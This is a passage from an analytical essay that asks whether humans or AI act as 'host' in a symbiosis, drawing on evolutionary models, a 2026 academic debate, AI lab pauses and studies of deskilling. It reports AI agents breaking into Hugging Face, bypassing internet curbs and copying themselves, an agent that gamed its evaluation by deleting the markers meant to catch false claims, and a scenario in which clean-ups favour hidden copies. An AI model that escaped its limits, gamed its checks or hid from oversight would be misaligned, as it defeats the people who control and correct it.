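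Lynch and colleagues have worked out when that happens, using a model in which neither partner can live alone and a symbiont's genes determine how much it gives to the host or takes from it. A mutant that takes more multiplies faster than its neighbours, so it tends to replace them within that host. Hosts also compete with one another, and a host full of symbionts that take more may leave fewer offspring. The outcome depends on whether selection is stronger among the symbionts within a host or among the hosts.

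The simplest version ignores the second level, by assuming that the symbiont's behaviour has no effect on the host's offspring. If mutations in either direction are equally common, the expected share of the symbiont's genes that are in the giving form is:

p = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 2β(2Nm + K)

Here K is the number of symbionts in each host, N is the number of hosts, β is the advantage a symbiont gets from each step towards taking, and m is the chance per generation that a host picks up a symbiont from elsewhere. With no selection, p would be 50%.

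If β is 0.001 and symbionts never move between hosts, p is 45% with 100 symbionts per host, so chance still largely decides the outcome. With 1,000 it falls to 12%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. Movement between hosts also lowers p. If there are a million hosts and one in a thousand picks up an outside symbiont each generation, p falls from 45% to about 1.5%, even with only 100 symbionts per host.

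When the symbiont's behaviour does affect the host's offspring, selection among hosts acts in the opposite direction. Strict inheritance of the symbiont from parent to offspring can then align the partners' interests, if the host population is large enough. But Lynch and colleagues found that the symbiont ended up exploiting the host under most of the conditions they examined. The host evolved too, but often ended up no better off than before the two began adapting to each other.

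This seems to contradict Keeling and McCutcheon, who see the host as the usual exploiter. The difference comes partly from the model's assumptions. The basic model gives every host a fixed number of symbionts, so it leaves out the control *Paramecium* has over its algae. It also applies only to partners that can't separate, and hosts like *Euplotes* avoid the problem by discarding their bacteria before they evolve very far. Both sides agree that two partners can be inseparable even if neither has gained from the union.

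### Where the features separate

In the mitochondrion's case, the cell has nearly every feature of a host. *Paramecium* controls its algae without holding their genes. *Euplotes* can't live without its bacteria, but they are replaceable. *Wolbachia* lives inside an insect that does all the reproducing, yet it influences which insects breed successfully.

Enclosure is the only feature that all the hosts in these cases share, but it applies least clearly to humans and AI. Among the other features, reproducing the whole is the best guide to what natural selection will favour in a merged unit, because the enclosed partner's lineage then lasts only as long as its host's. Control of numbers is a better guide to how one partner can treat the other in the meantime. The same partner usually has both features, but *Wolbachia* shows that a host can reproduce the whole without fully controlling which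 merged units reproduce.

| Feature | What the cases show | The matching question about humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encloses the other | True of every host here, but the enclosed partner may have invaded, and *Wolbachia* alters its host's breeding from inside | Does either side house the other, whether in a body, a data centre or an institution? |
| Controls the other's numbers and division | *Paramecium* keeps few algae in bright light, but some cicadas must carry extra *Hodgkinia* | Who decides how many copies of an AI run, and could AI affect how many children people have? |
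| Holds the heritable information | The nucleus encodes most of the mitochondrion, but *Paramecium* controls its algae without their genes | Where is the information needed to rebuild each side, and who can change it? |
| Can live alone | Aphids and *Euplotes* are hosts that can't, and *Paramecium*'s algae can but don't always get out | Which side could carry on without the other, and could it actually leave? |
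| Reproduces the whole when it reproduces | True of aphids and of cells with mitochondria, but *Euplotes* keeps changing its bacteria | When a new human-AI unit appears, did a human birth or the copying of an AI produce it? |
| Is hard to replace | *Euplotes* and some cicadas have swapped symbionts, but no complex cell is known to have swapped its mitochondria | Is it easier for people to switch AI systems, or for an AI-run organisation to switch people? |
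| Is one where the other is many | Usual, but the nitroplast is one to a cell, and large numbers can help selfish symbionts evolve | Does one person use many AI systems or does one AI serve many people, and on which side do variants compete? |

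## Who controls the copying and selection of AI systems

People who think humans are the host point out that AI multiplies only when somebody copies it. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) anticipated this argument about machines in general. In a treatise within the novel, a scholar who fears that machines will evolve past their makers considers the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to build them. He replies that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

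The scholar also answers the objection that machines rarely make things of their own kind. He says a butterfly also produces something unlike itself, an egg that may become a butterfly. He grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system at present", but adds that they acquired the beginnings of a mouth and stomach only recently.

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan later made the same comparison in *Understanding Media* (1964), writing that humans become "the sex organs of the machine world", like bees among plants. He added a motive that Butler's clover passage leaves out, which is that people gain wealth from machines, much as bees get nectar from plants. People could therefore keep multiplying machines for their own reasons, without anyone deciding that there should be more machines.

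The clover example shows that one can take part in another's reproduction without controlling it, but taking part doesn't rule out control. In Butler's story, the treatise persuades the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machines, while bees could never agree to destroy clover.

### Four kinds of control

Control over AI's reproduction can mean at least four things. The first is carrying out the copying, which for AI includes both starting new instances of a model and building its successor. The second is being able to stop the copying. The third is choosing which versions to keep, release and build on. The fourth is setting the criteria for success, because the choice will favour versions that meet them.

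Different people can control different parts of copying and selection. In horse racing, stable staff handle the mating, a stallion's owner can refuse to breed from him, and the owners of mares choose among the stallions on offer. But race organisers set the length of the important races, which gives them a large say in whether breeders produce sprinters or long-distance horses.

If people only copied AI systems, they would be in the position of bumblebees pollinating clover. Bees carry out part of the clover's reproduction, and because they prefer some flowers to others, they influence which plants leave seed. But they can't decide what clover should be like, or hold back because they dislike what it is becoming. A plant breeder, by contrast, chooses the variants and sets the criteria, even if a machine does the sowing.

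### The 2026 debate about evolvable AI

Much of the recent argument about human control appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It began in April with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry introduced a distinction between breeder scenarios, where humans control AI's reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where they do not. They call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

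Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a digital world Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no goals set by Ray. Some became parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The neighbours evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. The programs did the copying and nobody chose among them, but Ray could still have switched off the computer. People can therefore lose control of selection and still be able to stop it, at least while everything runs on one machine.

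Müller and his co-authors don't think the breeder's position is secure either. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape from farmers. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that gives humans control over other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism doesn't need to be clever to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

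The press release also argues that imperfect control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 unwanted copies of an AI are running, and 10 of them are better at hiding. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders. About 10 ordinary copies and 5 hiders remain, so the hiders' share has risen from 1% to about a third. If the population grows back to 1,000 in those proportions and is cleaned up again, about 96% of the survivors will be hiders. These figures are invented, but any clean-up that misses hiders more often than ordinary copies will increase the hiders' share.

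This argument applies only to copies that can multiply between clean-ups, and Müller and his co-authors don't claim that AI has reached that stage. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledge that people still maintain AI systems and that self-improvement experiments largely stay in sandboxes (isolated test environments). A commentary on Open Forum accepts much of their analysis but argues that the trends they describe aren't yet evidence of a major transition, because the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

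Boudry argues in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal, that the ecosystem scenario is further off. The letter condenses his longer essay in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where the argument is easier to follow.

The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose AI agents rewrite their own code. The system picks an agent from its archive, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see the machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that success depends largely on two sets of coding problems chosen by the human designers. The agents copy and vary the code, but people still decide what counts as success.

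Müller and his co-authors also objected that Boudry and Friederich's case for domestication assumes centralised control. When developers publish a model's weights, many people can copy and modify it. Even if the developer selects for docility, platforms may then select for engagement and attackers for usefulness in attacks. Boudry answers that breeding does not require central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and he argues that a mixture of preferences makes it less likely that every AI will evolve in the same dangerous direction.

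That is a good answer to the claim that selection has become blind, but it doesn't answer the worry about stopping. Having many breeders protects the diversity of the population and also makes a line harder to end. A single breeder can end a line of dogs by keeping them from mating, whereas thousands of breeders with their own dogs would all have to agree.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also think the breeding of AI by humans could go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They note that AI systems in tests have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They don't attribute this to evolution,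 but see it as a possible way into the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry continues the argument in his blog post *What Does AI Want?*, where he objects that precaution has downsides too. He cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as cases where it did more harm than good. He accepts the point about outward behaviour but repeats his earlier reply that breeders managed without knowing any genetics.

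The comparison with animal breeding is limited because all instances of an AI model share the same weights, and therefore any fault, whereas every dog is different and a bad-tempered one can bite only the people it meets. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation out of every ten million. A developer who tests it on 100,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. A developer can therefore choose carefully among variants and still release one with a serious defect.

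The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral by accident or malice. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Müller and his co-authors fear that AI could replace or dominate humans. The two sides differ mostly on how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

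### Turning the distinction into something measurable

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work in medical research in India, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026). But they think regulators can't enforce it until somebody specifies when a system has moved from one towards the other. They propose asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?"

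They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next;
- how variation arises, for example through fine-tuning, merging models or self-modification;
- which selection pressures act on it, such as benchmarks, user engagement or the need to evade controls;
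- what it can reach, including browsers, cloud resources and robots.

The second property matters because an AI system can change without any change to its weights. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a run. A developer who inspected only the weights would miss these changes, so Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories and tools as well as models.

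Rana and Singh would also tie release to limits such as no unsupervised self-deployment, no acquisition of cloud computing by the AI itself, and shutdown tests that the system must pass under unfamiliar conditions. These limits are easier to audit than a general duty to keep AI under control. But they are mostly prohibitions that a system either obeys or breaks, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each of the five properties would be too much. The limits are also easiest to enforce on a company that runs its own models.

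That qualification matters for all four kinds of control. Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". In late 2026, the balance of control looks quite different in the two cases.

| Kind of control | Models that a company keeps to itself | Open-weight models |
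|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the copying | Weakening, as software starts instances and AI writes much of the code for successors | Open to anyone with suitable hardware |
| Being able to stop it | Firm, but only for each company's own models | Lost once people have downloaded the weights |
| Choosing among variants | Weakening, as AI leads more of the research | Spread among many people |
| Setting what counts as success | Firm in the sense that people write the criteria | Spread among many people with different aims |

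### How much of the work AI now does

When demand for a chatbot rises, software can start more instances automatically. Building successors used to be much more clearly human work, but that is changing quickly. Preston Estep's *Instrumental succession* cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

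By Butler's reasoning, this figure matters less than it seems to, because people who direct and review AI's code can still decide what it is for, just as an architect keeps control of a house that others build.

A smaller figure from Anthropic is more worrying. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Whoever leads a research project decides which ideas to try and which to drop, so this share is evidence about who chooses among variants as well as who carries out the work. Anthropic counts only work under human supervision, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check either number.

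Judging by OpenAI's figures, people still seem to do a good deal of the work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built an automated research intern that could handle well-defined tasks of a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that the agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

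Estep thinks these trends will continue even if no AI seizes control. He argues that the people who control AI already do for it what theorists feared it would do for itself. They protect it from attack and theft, secure money and electricity for it, and work to make it more capable. Like McLuhan's bees, they do this for their own reasons, which are commercial. As AI takes over more of this work, he expects it to make more of the decisions too, with people moving from doing the work to reviewing it and then to supervising from a distance.

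Estep compares this to a car with both a self-driving system and full controls for a human driver. The system learns from the driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because in real companies nobody designs the handover and it is almost invisible. He also doesn't show that the handover must be complete. Reviewers who found that AI's work was getting worse could take back some of the work, as long as they could still judge its quality.

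### Whether anyone can stop it

The best evidence that people can still stop AI development is that companies paused parts of it several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

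A second OpenAI pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), quoted the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Within days, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits.

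These decisions cost money and delayed products in a very competitive industry, so they are stronger evidence than a promise in a policy document. Bees make no comparable decisions, but a company that can decide not to train a successor, or not to release one it has trained, still has real control over how AI reproduces.

People can stop only what they notice, though. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July.

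Each company can also stop only itself, and a company that stops while its rivals carry on may lose customers and influence over what happens next. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but the change made its decision to pause depend on what other companies were doing.

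In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, which suggests that a company slowing down alone would be at a disadvantage. Mark Zuckerberg, who had delayed a Meta model, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Nobody has yet shown that the whole industry can pause, as individual companies have. Estep adds that controllers might not want to shut down an AI that ran critical infrastructure, even if they could.

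A developer loses control of copying most clearly when it publishes a model's weights. Copies may then sit on thousands of computers in many countries. The developer can withdraw its own copy and publish a better model, but it can't recall the others. A regulator could order large hosting sites to take the model down, which would make it harder to find but wouldn't remove copies people had already saved.

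Some of the proposed safeguards don't fit open-weight models. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors recommend "absolute and complete" centralised human control of AI's reproduction. A developer that publishes its weights cannot keep that control. Rana and Singh would require variants to carry signatures that the developer can revoke, but revoking one stops a model only if the person running it checks the signature.

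This removes only one of the four kinds of control. A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and people still choose which open-weight models to use and modify. But if one of these models began to spread without human help, nobody could withdraw it. A closed model that had copied itself out of its developer's servers would pose the same problem, so the two columns of the table differ only as long as companies keep their weights secure.

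### Choosing well and aiming at the right thing

Developers can let AI choose among variants while people keep control of the criteria. Anthropic already does something like this. Estep describes how the company trains Claude partly on feedback from AI, which judges answers by principles that people wrote. The AI applies these principles far more often than any group of people could.

Whether this is enough depends on how good the criteria are. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a system that directs its own improvement towards a slightly wrong target. Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, and its behaviour is the probability that it chooses the first. The environment then changes, and the best probability moves from 0.40 to 0.60. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best probability.

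Lo and Zhao measured how long a population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing. With natural selection alone, it took about 145 generations. When individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22. When an agent could also generate one variant of itself each generation and keep the improvement, it took 6.2, and with ten variants it took 3.9.

In these runs the agent was aiming at the right value. Lo and Zhao then proved that if the evaluator's target is wrong, the agent approaches it just as fast as it would have approached the right one. Generating more variants gets it there sooner, and by the evaluator's measure it keeps improving.

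Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the best value is 0.60. By Lo and Zhao's formula, an agent that settles at 0.55 loses about 0.005 of growth per generation, about 94% less than the 0.081 it lost before it began to adapt. The evaluator would see no reason for it to change further, so the remaining loss is permanent for that agent.

The population eventually recovers because natural selection responds to actual offspring, not to the evaluator. The few individuals that behaved correctly outgrow the rest. With a target of 0.55, their advantage is so small that the population's remaining loss shrinks by only about 1% per generation in the long run. Selection therefore corrects the error from a nearly correct target more slowly than the error from a very wrong one. The correction also requires some individuals with the right behaviour to survive, so a developer that built every successor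 from one line of models might have no better models to fall back on.

The model is far simpler than any real AI system, and real developers can rewrite a target once they realise it is wrong. But something similar happened on a small scale with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Boudry's example of human control. One of its agents achieved a perfect evaluation score by removing the markers used to detect false claims about using tools. People had set the criterion, as Boudry says, but the agent met it without doing what they wanted.

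At least on paper, people still have the most control over what counts as success, because they write the benchmarks, principles and research priorities. That control gives them less influence when they can't tell a real improvement from a high score. As AI does more of the choosing, developers will need more evidence that doesn't come from the same AI, such as independent tests and what happens when people use the model.

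## Who depends on whom, and who directs whom

People can judge AI's work only while they know enough to tell good work from bad. If they stop practising because AI does the work, they may lose that knowledge and, with it, some of their control over AI. Dependence and direction therefore affect each other, but people can depend on someone and still direct them, as when a king depends on his cook for every meal but decides what the cook makes.

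### What leaving would cost

One way to measure how much one partner depends on another is to ask what it would lose if they separated. Suppose a doctor finds growths in the bowel in 30 of every 100 patients, and in 38 with the help of AI. If the AI is taken away and she goes back to 30, she has lost only its help. If she drops to 25, she has also lost some of her earlier skill. She may return to 30 after a few months of practice, so the loss can change over time.

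Measured this way, human dependence on AI can have four depths.

| Depth | What happens if the AI goes | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | People work as they did before they had it | Nothing, apart from giving up the benefits |
| Lost skill | People do worse than before, or worse than people who never had it | Practice and teaching |
| Institutions that no longer work without it | A hospital or bank can't do its job, even if many of its staff are competent | New staff, records and procedures |
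| Inherited incapacity | Children are born unable to manage without it | Genetic change, or a substitute for the AI |

Only inherited incapacity matches the organelle. A mitochondrion can't relearn how to live alone, because its lineage no longer has the genes for it.

Humans do inherit incapacities, though AI hasn't caused any of them. Our distant primate ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because their food supplied enough of it, so people today have to get it from their diet. Humans have also depended on technology for a very long time. In *Becoming human in the age of AI* (2026), the archaeologist Högberg calls humans "obligatory tool users" and dates the earliest known stone tools to about 3.3 million years ago. But people don't generally conclude from this dependence that their tools direct them.

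For AI to produce an inherited incapacity, it would have to remove the disadvantage of lacking some inborn ability and keep doing so for a very long time. Suppose a gene needed for the ability breaks in one of every 100,000 copies that parents pass on, and AI makes the damage harmless. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, only about 1% of copies would be broken. The damage would spread faster if it were useful, but even if each broken copy gave a 1% reproductive advantage, a broken version that began as one in 10,000 copies would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to make up half of all copies.

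Medicine could create dependence more quickly. Some men produce very few sperm because part of their Y chromosome is missing. Doctors can now help them have children by injecting a single sperm into an egg, but a son conceived this way inherits the deletion and may need the same treatment. If AI became essential to treatments like this one, some people would be born needing it to have children. Help with tasks like writing emails wouldn't create this kind of dependence, because AI would have to help people have children they couldn't otherwise have.

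### Do doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancers. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and the date of each examination then determined whether doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a specialist's review of the study, reports that 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did 795 unassisted examinations before and 648 after. Their detection rate fell from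 28.4% to 22.4% of patients.

If AI caused that drop, experienced doctors lost a good part of their skill within three months. But Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. For these reasons, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the finding as a contested first signal.

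Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports that the study's detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. This is hard to interpret, because AI raises detection in most randomised trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the drop in unassisted examinations had nothing to do with skill. It is also possible that the doctors got worse and AI made up only half the loss.

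A Norwegian trial came closer to testing separation, because each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

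| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. Six of the 13 doctors finished with lower rates than they started with, five finished with higher rates, and two stayed about the same. By the definition above, these doctors depended on AI only for convenience.

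The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and they were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary, since the doctors there were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

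A third study supports the Norwegian result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider medical literature and concluded that nobody has yet established how large or lasting such effects are. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams a checking tool at different times, in random order, and regularly testing everyone without it. Researchers could then separate lost skill from changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort, which a before-and-after comparison can't do.

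### Do people learn less in the first place?

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning new skills. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

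One group of students practised with a tutor that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second had a tutor with safeguards, including input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third used only its normal materials. During practice, the ordinary tutor raised grades by 48% and the safeguarded one by 127%. After losing access, students who had used the ordinary tutor got grades 17% lower than those in the third group. The safeguards largely prevented this drop.

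The students learned less than they would have by practising alone, because many used the tutor as a "crutch", though they didn't lose any ability they started with. Never learning a skill matters more for long-term dependence than falling out of practice. A doctor who is out of practice can teach or retrain, but a generation that never learned a skill has to get it from books, older people or AI itself.

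Adults show a similar effect after only a few minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, some participants worked through 12 problems with GPT-5, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of them, and people who had worked alone solved 74%.

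Part of that gap was an unintended result of the study's design. The team dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people who had worked alone but only six who had AI to answer for them. So the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). The AI group also skipped more problems, but this time the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

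In the second experiment, the damage was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, whereas people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. But the Turkish trial, in which the researchers decided who got hints, points the same way.

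Other recent evidence is weaker or mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may not be an effect of using AI. A small randomised study by Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. *Brainrot* (2026) also describes a trial of almost 1,000 management consultants who did better at unfamiliar data-science tasks with AI than without it. The trial measured that gain while they still had AI, so it doesn't show what they would lose if it were taken away.

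None of these experiments shows lasting harm, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out about the school, fractions and programming studies. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the AI, so some of the effect could be annoyance or a disrupted rhythm that would pass by the next morning.

### Could a lost skill be lost for good?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that it could, using a model inspired by the aphid's *Buchnera* bacteria, which went from about 4,300 genes to 580 as their host supplied what they needed. In the model, human capability H runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time at the rate:

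α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, α is how fast they learn and β is how fast they forget. The first part, learning, is larger when people do more of the work themselves and when they already have some skill to build on. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. The second part, forgetting, grows with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others around them delegate.

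In simulations of the model, human capability collapses suddenly as AI approaches expert level. People keep more than 80% of their full capability if AI is less than 80% as capable as an expert, but about 59% if it is 85% as capable and only 16% if it is 90% as capable. Park and colleagues say that once a society crosses this threshold, recovery would be prohibitively slow even if it removed the AI, taking a time of roughly 1/(αε).

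The paper's equation doesn't support that figure. If people stop delegating completely (D = 0) and start with no skill, the equation has them regain half of full capability in about 4.6/α. With α at 0.1 a year and ε at 0.01, that is 46 years, whereas 1/(αε) would be 1,000. In the model, people stay dependent mostly because they keep delegating. That is a real danger, but unlike *Buchnera*, which can't choose to recover its lost genes, people could in principle decide to stop.

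The evidence for the threshold is also thin. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four fields, including colonoscopy and flying, from a single observation, so the model was bound to match it. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they measured delegation by internet access, and most of the period came before chatbots. By their own estimate, based on test scores, GPT-4 had reached 86% of expert level in March 2023, so if the threshold is real, people crossed it more than three years ago.

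The most useful result may be that, in the simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. The exact figure depends on the model, but pilots already practise manual flying to maintain their skills. Such rules could also protect people's ability to notice AI's mistakes.

An institution's dependence is harder to study than a person's, because few organisations will switch off a system to see what happens, though accidents sometimes shut systems down. In 2017 malicious software wiped out most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff worked largely by hand for ten days while the company rebuilt its systems, and that volumes fell by only about 20%. Maersk still had employees who understood the business without the software. A company that had replaced those employees with AI would presumably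 do much worse, and might not find out how dependent it was until the system failed.

### What AI needs from people

Today, separation would harm AI far more than it would harm people. Without people to run power stations, repair equipment and deliver parts, data centres would begin to fail, probably within days. Making new chips would be even harder. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on specialised suppliers in many countries.

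Software already handles many of the failures that interrupt AI training. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Only three needed significant human intervention, and automated systems dealt with the others. But restarting a program is much easier than replacing a broken chip, and nobody has automated the factories and mines needed to make a new one.

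AI also needs data and money from people. Language models learned mostly from human writing, and Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse. Developers have since found ways to use machine-made text that people or automatic tests have checked, so the need for new human writing may be weakening. Money still comes from customers and investors, and companies that can't pay for electricity have to switch off their models.

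Separation doesn't affect software in quite the same way as an organism, though. A person cut off from food dies, but people could restart a model from its stored weights years after its electricity failed.

AI's dependence could also end much sooner than an organelle's. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, thinks AI is moving towards copying itself with no human involvement "except perhaps the provision of energy". He expects people and machines to drift apart into the different environments that suit them, which is nearly the opposite of a merger. He doesn't explain how AI would manage without human chip-makers and repair crews. Still, everything AI needs from people is work that engineers can try to automate, whereas a mitochondrion would have to recover hundreds of lost genes to live independently.

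People currently have a good deal of leverage over AI, but it is unevenly spread. A strike by chip engineers or power workers could stop AI, while a boycott by a few thousand chatbot users could not. These workers keep their leverage only as long as AI depends on them.

### When software gives the orders

AI can direct people even while it depends on them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves when it asked them to.

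Claude ran the shop poorly and lost money overall. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a later phase of the project, it responded to reports of theft by offering an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Newer models are more capable, so these mistakes are weak evidence about what AI could manage now.

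The shop is more informative about authority. Claude gave orders there, but people had set up the arrangement, and either company could have ended it at any time. Staff followed Claude's instructions because their employers had agreed to the test. Customers also had some control, since they could argue the prices down.

Many workers already take instructions from much simpler software, and they have far less say than Anthropic's customers did. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a research review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, describes employers using software to restrict what workers can do, recommend what they should do, rate them, and reward or replace them. Workers sometimes resist, for example by comparing notes about how the software behaves.

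In 2019 The Verge reported that a system in Amazon's warehouses tracked each worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. So the company could override it, and a supervisor could in individual cases, but a packer could only appeal to a supervisor or the company.

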